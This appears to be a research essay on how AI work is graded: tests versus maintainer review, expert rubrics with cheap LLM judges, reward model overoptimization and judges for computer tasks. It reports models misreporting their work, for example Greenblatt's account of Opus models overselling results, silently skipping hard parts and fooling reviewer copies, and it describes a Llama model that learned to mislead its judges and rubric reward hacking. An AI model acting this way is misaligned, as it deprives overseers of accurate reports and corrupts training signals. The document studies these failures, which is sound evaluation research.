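| Model | Test-passing changes reviewed | Time horizon, graded by tests | Time horizon, graded by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
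| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, but METR is confident that the tests overstate the horizon by a lot. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests about equally often, but the maintainers judged GPT-5's code much worse. A lab looking only at test results would have missed most of that difference.

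Some rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others were for code that broke something else or didn't solve the reported problem, so the tests missed errors as well as style problems. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to confirm one specific change, and such tests may fail a different solution that works. But when METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, they found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. People had already screened SWE-bench Verified for overly strict tests, so other collections may have more of them.

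METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and it does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. The changes were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions. The results aren't directly comparable with those of an earlier study from 2025, in which METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks where the human versions averaged more than 500 lines.

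### What the cheaper grade teaches

METR studied finished models, so its results don't establish that training on tests caused the faults. The group comparison used to train R1-Zero shows how it could. If ten of 16 attempts at a problem pass the tests, and four of those ten would satisfy a maintainer, scoring by the tests gives all ten an advantage of about +0.77 and the six that fail −1.29. The update then encourages the six sloppy passing solutions as much as the four good ones. If the maintainer's decision were the score, the good solutions would get +1.73 and the sloppy ones −0.58.

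As the model improves, it learns even less from the tests, and once all 16 attempts at a problem pass, more training on it can't improve the quality of the code.

Replacing the tests with maintainers would be expensive. If a review takes 20 minutes and a maintainer earns $100 an hour, one grade costs about $33. Grading 64 attempts at each of 1,000 problems would cost $2.1 million, and the laboratory would have to find reviewers who know each project well enough.

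Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, pays for part of this judgment in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented a benchmark meant to measure whether a maintainer would accept a model's change. In the version described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the model works alone on a real, difficult problem from an open-source project. Its change is then graded using tests the model hasn't seen and a rubric written by maintainers, which covers whether the change behaves correctly, breaks existing features, is written cleanly and follows the project's conventions.

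Writing a rubric turns much of the maintainer's time into a fixed cost. At $100 an hour, a rubric that takes five hours to write costs $500, or about $1.56 for each of 320 attempts, plus the cost of applying it. The saving depends on how well maintainers can foresee what will go wrong, because a reviewer who reads the finished code can object to faults that the rubric's author didn't think to include.

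Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, again tests whether a maintainer would merge the change. The following month, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported a score of 49.1% for that model, the highest in the company's comparison. The problems differ from METR's, so the score can't measure how much the gap has narrowed since 2025. But the leading models still fall short on about half of these hard problems when the standard includes quality.

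### Research and office work graded by hand

Much professional work has no tests. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried to hand three of his own tasks to AI in February 2026. Claude Code built a working web interface for an economic model, but many of the economic model's predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey results. Ho gave it about forty comments over two rounds of revision, but still found so many small errors that he would rather have started again. When asked to move a finished article into the newsletter's publishing software, ChatGPT's agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

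Epoch later turned this into a regular evaluation. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on Epoch's own work, including graphic design and planning research, by the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have sent the work back for revision on every task. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met mostly the easier criteria. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

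In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra presented these empty answers as a main finding about what the models could do. A program can easily count empty answers, but without an expert who understands the experiment, it would be hard to see that the finding came from a mistake in the setup.

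In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the next round, which covered six models. None reached Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad sign for using them as graders.

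Claude Fable 5.2 met about 82% of the criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two score roughly the same on Epoch's benchmark index. As with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the expensive grade showed a large difference that did not appear in the cheap ones.

OpenAI's figures for its own research are harder to explain by the difficulty of grading. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. A program can check a good deal of that code by measuring its speed and comparing its output with the old version's, so the low success rate is unlikely to be because the work is hard to grade.

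People still do most of the judging about which research to pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes the company's agents as a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined projects of up to a few days, while its staff set priorities and choose which ideas and results to follow up.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The goal was measurable, so here too the models' failure looks more like a lack of ability than a lack of grades. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups, which grading by test score can't penalize.

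### Greenblatt's argument about overselling

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had described the same habit six months earlier in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had been running Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on long projects with little supervision, and found that they oversold their work, left out problems, and said they had finished when they clearly hadn't. On very hard tasks, they often cheated without making this clear. These problems were worst on large tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check.

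In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations. It often skipped substantial parts, which tended to be the ones where it was most likely to fail, and didn't mention this in its report. Yet when he asked a model whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not.

Greenblatt also tried having a second copy of the AI review the first one's work. The reviewer caught the simpler cases, but misleading reports sometimes convinced it that the work had succeeded, occasionally even when he had told it which kind of cheating to look for. Runs that involved cheating could look better to the reviewer than honest runs that had achieved more. Training a model on such a reviewer's grades would make the problem worse.

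These are mainly one user's observations, and he says his way of working makes the problems more common and easier to see. People who work closely with an AI on ordinary programming should run into them much less often. Some users told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells less. He says that in many of his examples he can't be sure whether the model was misleading him or couldn't do the task.

His explanation is a separate claim. Greenblatt expects that the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. A small calculation shows why this could happen. Say a task has ten parts worth one point each, and the model has skipped two. If it admits this, it scores 8. If it hides the omission, it scores 10 when the grader doesn't notice. When the grader does notice, it takes off the two missing points and a further penalty for hiding them. With d as the chance that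 the grader notices, admitting the omission earns more on average only if

d × (2 + penalty) > 2

A grader that always catches dishonesty needs only a tiny penalty. One that catches it half the time needs a penalty of more than 2 points, and one that catches it a fifth of the time needs more than 8, which would wipe out the model's whole score. Cheap graders catch less, so they need harsher penalties, which do harm when the grader wrongly flags an honest model.

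Greenblatt's observations fit this account, since the models left out the parts where failure would have been most visible and could say what they'd left out when he asked. Other explanations also fit. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context, the amount of text a model can work with at once, so it may have learned to finish early to avoid being cut off. A penalty for long answers could also have taught it to finish early. Greenblatt raises both possibilities and isn't sure how much of the problem would remain if developers graded every existing training task perfectly. Testing the claim requires comparing models trained with better and worse graders, which can't be done just by using finished models.

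For tasks about as hard to check as his own, he gives a 70% chance that these particular problems will be much smaller within a year, and a 45% chance that they will be almost gone. But he thinks similar behavior will very likely persist on work where experts often disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it.

### What a larger grading budget can fix

Those two groups of tasks need different remedies, although people often call both "hard to verify". When checking is merely expensive, as with a maintainer's review or a banker's reading of a spreadsheet, a qualified person can reach a verdict, and a laboratory with more money can pay for more verdicts. The economic model from earlier applies directly to these tasks, and a subsidy has the clearest effect on them.

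It may take two years to find out whether a research idea was fruitful or a program was easy to maintain, and by then the laboratory will have replaced the model several times. The laboratory can't speed this up by spending more. It can pay experts to predict the result, but the training is then only as good as their predictions.

When quality is partly a matter of taste, the laboratory can pay several people to grade the same work. The maintainers in METR's study accepted 68% of changes that their projects had already merged. If every rejection were an independent mistake, a majority vote of five maintainers would accept about 81% of such changes, at five times the price. But some of the rejections presumably reflect real differences in what maintainers want, and adding graders won't resolve those differences, so the laboratory has to choose whose standard to train on.

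Spending more on grading helps least with conceptual questions that nobody knows how to check, because extra grades don't correct a mistake that all the experts share. A laboratory could do better by paying for research into how to check the answers, such as by breaking an argument into steps that people can judge, than by buying more opinions of the whole argument.

One piece of work can need several of these checks. In Epoch's pilot experiment, an expert had to spend time finding the low token limit, and judging whether the experiment was worth running might take years.

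### Evidence that models are improving anyway

AI is clearly improving at work that is expensive to grade, although such work should improve more slowly, or not at all, if training favors what is cheap to grade. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tracks real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and design, where human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. When the test came out, the best AI did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%, twice as many as Claude Opus 4.8. Both better models and better software around them contributed to the increase.

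METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, also reports improvement on tasks that are hard to score. In Epoch's own evaluation, Claude Fable met 65% of the criteria in the first report and 82% in the second, while GPT Astra stayed at 65%. The two reports may not have used the same set of tasks.

Progress can also go unnoticed when people judge work only as acceptable or not. In the test that asked models to reproduce an experiment, code by GPT-4.1 or o3 that looked mostly correct could fail because of an error as small as a missing minus sign.

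If a piece of work must meet ten criteria and the model meets each one independently 65% of the time, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time. At 82% per criterion it succeeds 14% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. A manager who can use only finished work would get almost nothing for a long time, then suddenly much more. This has already happened at Epoch, where Fable 5.1 became good enough at making basic charts that the organization dropped the task from its evaluation and now partly automates it.

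It is unclear whether AI improves more slowly at work that is hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but cautioned that work without automatic checks may not have seen the same acceleration. In METR's data on code, there was a gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance in 2025, but the data are too noisy to show whether it was growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

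### Telling poor grading from plain difficulty

Slower progress on hard-to-check work wouldn't prove that grading is the cause, because such work may also be harder to do. ChatGPT's agent failed to move footnotes from one program to another, even though that task is easy for a person to do and for a program to check. Laboratories may also care less about some kinds of work. Ho points out that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineers, with a median salary of $133,000, and about 350,000 people in writing jobs, who earn around $70,000. By that measure, the market for software work is roughly nine times as large, which would give laboratories a reason to favor coding even if a program could grade prose.

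A useful first step is to ask the model for the missing quality. If its code becomes acceptable once the prompt tells it to follow the project's conventions, the model already had the ability, but training had failed to make it use that ability by default. METR expects better prompting to help in this way, and Greenblatt's models could list what they had skipped. Owen's result is different, since rewording the prompt is unlikely to get a model from 2% of a human invention to the whole of it.

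A more direct test would change only the grader. A laboratory could train two copies of a model on the same problems, with the same number of attempts, and score one copy on tests alone and the other on tests plus a maintainer's rubric. Maintainers would then review both copies' work on new problems without knowing which copy produced it. If they accepted more of the second copy's work while both copies passed the tests equally often, the original shortfall came at least partly from the grading. If they accepted no more of it, either the rubric was a poor substitute for their judgment or the work was beyond the model. Reviewing 200 changes from each copy would cost about $13,000 at $33 a review. That sample would be large enough to detect a rise in acceptance from 35% to 50%, but not one from 35% to 40%.

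## Medical, legal and financial answers graded by inexpensive judges

Experts in medicine, law and finance can write rubrics for questions in their fields, as maintainers do for Cognition's programming tasks. An LLM judge then applies the rubric to every answer. Some judges cost more than a thousand times as much as others, so a lab needs to know how good a judge has to be.

### How a rubric turns an answer into a score

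A criterion's weight is positive for something the answer should do and negative for a fault. The score is

score = sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of the positive weights

Suppose someone asks whether to go to the hospital after losing consciousness. The rubric gives 10 points for telling them to go and subtracts 5 for inaccurate information, and the total is divided by the 10 points available. An accurate answer that tells them to go scores 10 ÷ 10 = 1. An answer that tells them to go but includes a false claim scores (10 − 5) ÷ 10 = 0.5. An answer that wrongly tells them to wait at home scores −5 ÷ 10 = −0.5.

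Some researchers rescale these scores from 0 to 1, which turns the three results into 1, 0.67 and 0. The rescaling doesn't affect training under the group comparison that DeepSeek used, because it leaves every advantage unchanged.

As Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, researchers gradually moved from one general grading prompt to a separate checklist, or rubric, for each question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned these rubrics into a training method in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. On 1,000 test conversations about health, the model trained with rubrics scored 35.9%, while a model trained on the judge's overall rating without a rubric scored 23.9%. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating, instead of grading each item and combining the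 results with a formula.

Rubrics helped the weakest judge most. In a separate comparison, training with a 7-billion-parameter judge gave a score of 22.0% without rubrics and 26.7% with them, close to the 27.9% for GPT-4o-mini with rubrics. Detailed rubrics can apparently make up for some of a small judge's limited knowledge.

### Who writes the criteria

The test conversations came from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

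For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 1,100 questions and 19,356 grading criteria. The legal contributors had law degrees, and those in finance had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years of experience. Each rubric has 10 to 30 criteria, with weights from −10 to +10. One negative criterion penalizes an answer for discussing a section of the US tax code irrelevant to the question. A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and other experts later agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

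If writing and checking one criterion takes ten minutes at $100 an hour, the PRBench rubrics cost about $320,000 and the HealthBench rubrics about $810,000. A language model can do much of this work. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini write rubrics from good reference answers, and a model trained with those rubrics scored 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for one trained with physicians' rubrics. When o3-mini wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the score was 32.0%. An expert may therefore contribute nearly as much by approving one good answer as by writing a rubric.

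The language model had more trouble anticipating faults. Leaving out the criteria that described common mistakes made no difference to the trained model's score. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that writing such criteria well requires an expert who knows what usually goes wrong.

Developers often choose a judge by how well it agrees with a trusted grader. Akyürek and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other, and chose it because it was cheaper than the alternatives. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) chose a judge for training by its agreement with reference judgments on 40 answers. The judge that agrees best may not train the best model, though agreement is a sensible criterion when the judge will only measure a finished model.

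### The September 2026 comparison of judges

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues tested this directly in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), where the "verifiers" are LLM judges. They tried 52 models as judges on hard HealthBench questions and selected 12 to grade answers during training. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 3,600 HealthBench conversations. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 225 legal and 269 financial questions from PRBench. Training took more than 11,000 hours on H100 graphics processors.

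Three reference judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) scored the trained models on questions kept out of training. These judges considered one criterion at a time with moderate reasoning, while the training judges considered up to three at once with little reasoning.

Each training step used 120 questions with 8 answers each, so a 100-step run on HealthBench took 96,000 grades. The last column below shows the study's prices multiplied by that number.

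| Judge | Tokens per answer graded | Price per 1,000 answers | 96,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (reference) | 21,321 | $133.20 | about $12,800 |
| GPT-5.5 (reference) | 17,093 | $99.70 | about $9,600 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5,498 | $0.77 | about $74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5,514 | $0.45 | about $43 |
| GPT oss 20B | 6,157 | $0.08 | about $8 |

Opus cost 296 times as much as Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, but used only about four times as many tokens, so most of the difference comes from the price per token. The price for GPT oss 20B, an open model from OpenAI, is unusually low because one supplier charged about a third of the list price. Even at the list price, grading the whole run would cost under $25.

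Plesner and colleagues completed 46 training runs, averaging roughly 250 processor-hours each, or $750 at an assumed $3 an hour. Grading a HealthBench run with Opus would have cost about 17 times as much.

The rubrics may cost more than grading with Opus. If each criterion takes ten minutes, the rubrics for the 3,600 training conversations would cost about $580,000. If a laboratory used them for only one run, they would cost $6 per graded answer, compared with 13 cents for grading with Opus and 0.05 cents with Gemma 4 26B. Once the judge is cheap, a laboratory saves more by reusing rubrics than by switching to an even cheaper judge.

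### What the cheap judges achieved

Plesner and colleagues highlight two low-cost judges. The first, Gemma 4 26B, cut grading costs by an average of 98.8% compared with the reference judges. Training with it achieved 95% of the improvement from the untrained model to the best model that any tested judge produced. The average loss was one point on a 100-point scale.

The second is the cheapest judge that agrees with a reference judge on at least 80% of verdicts, or the cheapest overall if none does. This was almost always GPT oss 20B. It saved 99.7% but captured only 82% of the gain, with an average loss of 2.7 points.

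The result was much worse than average on the mix of hard and easier HealthBench questions, where the second choice captured 46% of the gain and lost 6.2 points. The loss appears even larger in the scores listed for individual judges. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 33, and training raised that to 37 with GPT oss 20B as the judge and to 45 with Gemma 4 26B. On these figures, GPT oss 20B captured only about a third of the gain, and choosing it over Gemma 4 26B would have saved $35 on the run.

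Inexpensive judges also did well in other experiments. In *QUBRIC* (2026), replacing the training judge with a smaller open model hardly changed the quality of the trained model. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one model with a specially adapted judge of 1.7 billion parameters and another with an ordinary judge of 8 billion. The model trained with the small judge scored 64% on science questions, against 59% for the other, and the large judge took 10.7 times as long to grade.

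### Why agreement is a poor way to rank judges

The next table gives results for eight of the 12 judges. Agreement is the share of a judge's verdicts on hard HealthBench questions that matched the reference judges' verdicts. The other columns give the trained models' scores out of 100.

| Training judge | Agreement | HealthBench hard, 8B model | HealthBench hard, 1.7B model | Finance, 8B model | Law, 8B model |
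|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 34 | 26 | 46 | 42 |
| GPT oss 120B | 82% | 31 | 20 | 38 | 37 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 28 | 21 | 45 | 41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 32 | 24 | 45 | 43 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 34 | 27 | 45 | 41 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 8 | 6 | – | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 29 | 19 | 45 | 41 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 21 | 3 | 34 | – |
| No training | – | 16 | 8 | 23 | 30 |

Agreement with the reference judges helps identify a very poor judge such as LFM2 24B, but it is much less useful for choosing among the rest. On the financial questions, GPT oss 120B agreed with the reference judges on 90% of verdicts and Qwen3 Next 80B on 81%, yet the model trained with GPT oss 120B scored 38 and the one trained with Qwen3 Next 80B scored 45.

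Plesner and colleagues compared 20 ways of choosing a judge. Choosing the judge with the best combined score on two measures of agreement captured 84% of the available gain, barely more than the 82% from choosing the cheapest judge without checking it. Choosing the cheapest worked partly by luck, because that judge was fairly accurate in this group.

Part of the explanation is that agreement counts every wrong verdict equally, whereas training depends on how the errors change the ranking of answers. Grading eight answers to one question on ten equally weighted criteria takes 80 verdicts. If a judge wrongly credits every answer with the same two criteria, its agreement is only 80%, but every score rises by 0.2, so the advantages are the same as a perfect judge would give. A second judge makes only four errors, all of them wrongly crediting the worst answer, so its agreement is 95%. But if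 the true scores run from 0.3 to 0.6, the worst answer now scores 0.7, and training encourages it more than any other.

Weights add to the mismatch because a mistake on a criterion worth 10 points changes the score ten times as much as a mistake on one worth 1 point, but a simple agreement rate counts them equally. Plesner and colleagues also measured agreement on a fixed set of answers, so their figures may become outdated during training, as reward models do.

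Random errors do less damage than systematic ones. If a judge reverses each verdict with probability e, the average gap between two answers' scores shrinks to (1 − 2e) times its true size. At an error rate of 20%, 60% of the gap remains, so the better answer still scores higher on average. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, randomly reversing up to 20% of coding test results lowered the trained model's score by only about one point.

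The choice of judge still matters. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small Qwen model using the same medical rubrics but five different judges. Its HealthBench score rose from 25.7 to between 29.6 and 33.9, depending on the judge, so the best judge produced about twice as much improvement as the worst.

Liu and colleagues also combined two inexpensive judges. When they averaged the judges' ratings, the model scored between its results with each judge alone. When they also excluded the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most, it scored 34.7, higher than with any single judge. Their best combination reached 36.4.

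### Runs that collapsed

Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges almost as often as Gemma 4 26B did, but all three models trained on its grades ended up worse than before training. Plesner and colleagues could not determine why. The judge may have favored its own style when grading the largest model, which was also Qwen3 8B, but that would not easily explain the decline in the two smaller ones.

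With LFM2 24B as judge, the largest model still improved on hard HealthBench questions. The smallest model collapsed, and its average answer shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49.

On the legal and financial questions, answers grew instead, from averages of about 1,900 and 2,400 tokens to about 4,900. The limit was 5,000 tokens, and by the end of training it cut off between 35% and 96% of answers, depending on the run. The highest figure came from the finance run with GPT oss 120B, which may help explain that model's low score. Liu and colleagues saw the same tendency in medicine, where 97% of answers reached the study's length limit after training with GPT oss 120B, compared with 4% before.

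This problem is cheap to fix because a program can count words for almost nothing. When Liu and colleagues added a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini, the average answer shrank by more than half and the score rose from 29.6 to 31.4. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes a newer test, HealthBench Professional, that adjusts its scores for length.

### Is a cheap judge good enough?

Plesner and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than the one in their title. Some of the cheapest judges they tested trained models about as well as the more expensive ones did. Grok 4.20, for example, cost about ten times as much as Gemma 4 26B in the initial screening. The model trained with Grok scored 32 on hard HealthBench questions and 46 on the mixed questions, while the model trained with Gemma scored 34 and 45. The researchers caution that their averages don't show that judges are interchangeable.

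The study didn't train any model with a reference judge, so we don't know how much more a better judge would have improved the scores. Training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge raised the largest model's score on hard HealthBench questions from 16 to 34. If Opus would have raised it to 40, Gemma captured only 75% of the possible gain. Plesner and colleagues ruled out this comparison because of its cost, but it would cost less with the lighter settings that the training judges used. With those settings, Opus cost about 80 times as much as Gemma 4 26B, which suggests around $3,400 for one run.

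The 95% figure is also somewhat inflated, because Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing which judges had trained the best models. A laboratory choosing a judge in advance wouldn't know this. They also didn't do controlled repeat runs, so a difference of one or two points could be due to chance.

Another weakness is that LLM judges both provided the training reward and measured success. All three reference judges gave the same verdict on 81.5% of criteria in one sample. Two human reviewers found no errors in 50 of Opus's verdicts, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of up to about 6%.

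Even a correct verdict on every criterion doesn't guarantee a better answer, because the rubric may leave something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with a strong judge. Leading models that weren't given the rubric preferred its answers from before this training on 78.4% of prompts. Plesner and colleagues scored their models only by rubric, so they would have missed such a decline.

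The runs were also short, at about 100 steps for HealthBench and 50 for PRBench. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write fiction against a fixed rubric. Its training score kept rising, but its stories stopped improving within a few hundred steps. A weak judge that works well for 100 steps may therefore cause problems in a longer run.

All four authors work at Handshake AI, which sells training data to AI laboratories. The company benefits if customers believe that rubric-based training is cheap to run, because they can then budget more for data. The study's prices and scores are detailed enough for others to check, but the company's financial interest is a reason for an independent group to repeat the study.

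The largest trained model had only 8 billion parameters, and the judges that worked well were all more capable than it on GDPval, a test of professional work. The two judges used in the runs that collapsed had the lowest GDPval scores of the 12. Two failures are too few to establish a rule, but leading laboratories may have a problem that developers of small models can avoid by renting a stronger judge for 45 cents per 1,000 answers. No stronger judge is available to a laboratory training the most capable model in the world.

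## Chat and computer tasks where weaker judges are fooled

The cheap judges that worked for Plesner and colleagues graded runs of about 100 steps or fewer. Longer training against an imperfect grader can reverse earlier gains, a problem researchers call reward model overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that as they optimized answers harder against a reward model, true quality rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

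### Why more training can make answers worse

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because tracking true quality with human labels would have cost too much. The model compared the answers in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimized answers against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

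They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one to keep. The true gain followed these curves:

best-of-n: true gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is how far the answers have moved from the original model's, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. The number α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, keeping the best of 10 answers improves true quality by 0.83 standard deviations. The gain peaks at 1.0 with the best of 150 and falls to 0.66 with the best of 60,000.

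The fall in true quality suggests that the small reward models were systematically wrong about the unusual answers that heavy optimization finds. Simple random error can't explain it. If the reward model's score were true quality plus random error, and the two varied equally, half of every gain in score would be real, so true quality would keep rising. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't solve the problem, since it had much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

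Buying more labels raises the peak, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit:

true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

M is the number of labeled comparisons, K is the KL divergence, σ is the spread in true quality, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the labels by 37%. At $1 a label, that increase costs about $300,000, and spending another $300,000 would raise the limit by less than 3%. Optimizing harder helps only while K is below the logarithm, so a developer who wants to double K has to roughly square the number of labels, from 1,000 to a million or more.

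Aouad and colleagues tested this with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The peak gain closely followed the square root of the logarithm of M, although a plain logarithm fit nearly as well. They chose among answers that a model had already written, so the result still needs a test in reinforcement learning.

### Judges that reason before they score

A reward model outputs a number without reasoning, which might make it easier to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that score immediately with judges that reason first in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge, GPT oss 120B, scored answers to general chat requests from 0 to 9. They trained the other judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce about 164,000 of these scores. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate GPT oss 120B's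 reasoning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

The non-reasoning judges were easy to game. Most of the chat models eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

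With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. One of the resulting chat models, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, also won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. That put it ahead of Gemini 2.5.

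Liu and colleagues read about 100 of the Llama model's answers and found that it had learned to mislead judges into giving high scores, using the same strategy every time. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to guard against the strategy, but it still worked. The two Qwen chat models did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so success at misleading judges may depend on the model.

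Without that inspection, the experiment would have seemed to show that a 4-billion-parameter judge is good enough to train a chat model. Reading 100 answers at two minutes each takes a little over three hours.

Testing the judges in advance would not have revealed the problem. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the reference judge, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 and the largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8. Another version of the 4-billion-parameter judge, which had learned to reason without seeing the reference judge's reasoning, scored 85.1. Chat models trained with that version got worse by the reference judge's standard, as did those trained with the non-reasoning judges.

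Reasoning also makes a judge use more compute. The 8-billion-parameter judge wrote an average of 982 tokens at high effort and 43 at low effort, and the low-effort version was easier to game. Running the reasoning judges took as many GPUs as training the chat model.

### Judging whether a computer task succeeded

The quality of a chat answer is partly a matter of opinion, but a computer task usually has a definite outcome, such as whether the agent saved the right file. A program can check the outcome only if someone has written a check for that task and the machine is still available to inspect, so developers also use LLM judges that read a record of the agent's actions and look at screenshots.

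*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 such judges on 1,019 recorded runs on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Three people labeled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The work took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per run. Sun and colleagues also picked out 284 hard runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. About 70% of the hard runs were failures, many of which looked like successes.

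The table compares three commercial judges with OS-Shepherd-9B, an open judge that Sun and colleagues trained, and the Qwen model they started from.

| Judge | Cost for all 1,019 runs | Accuracy, all runs | Accuracy, hard runs | Hard failures caught | Hard successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about $100 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | $45 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% | 66.3% |
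| Gemini 3 Flash | under $3 | 87.0% | 57.0% | 44.4% | 86.0% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 86.1% | 60.2% | 57.6% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | – | 76.7% | 39.4% | 14.1% | 97.7% |

Over the full set, a developer can cut the price 42-fold and lose only about 3 points of accuracy. On the hard runs, Gemini 3 Flash, the best commercial judge that costs under $3, is nearly 13 points behind Opus. The full-set average doesn't show this gap because most runs are easy to judge. The table implies that Opus was right on about 97% of the other 735 runs and Gemini 3 Flash on about 99%, so all of Opus's advantage comes from the hard runs.

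Even Opus's 69.7% is poor, since a judge that called every hard run a failure would score the same. Gemini 3 Flash mostly errs by accepting failed runs. It accepted about 110 of the 198 hard failures, compared with about 60 for Opus.

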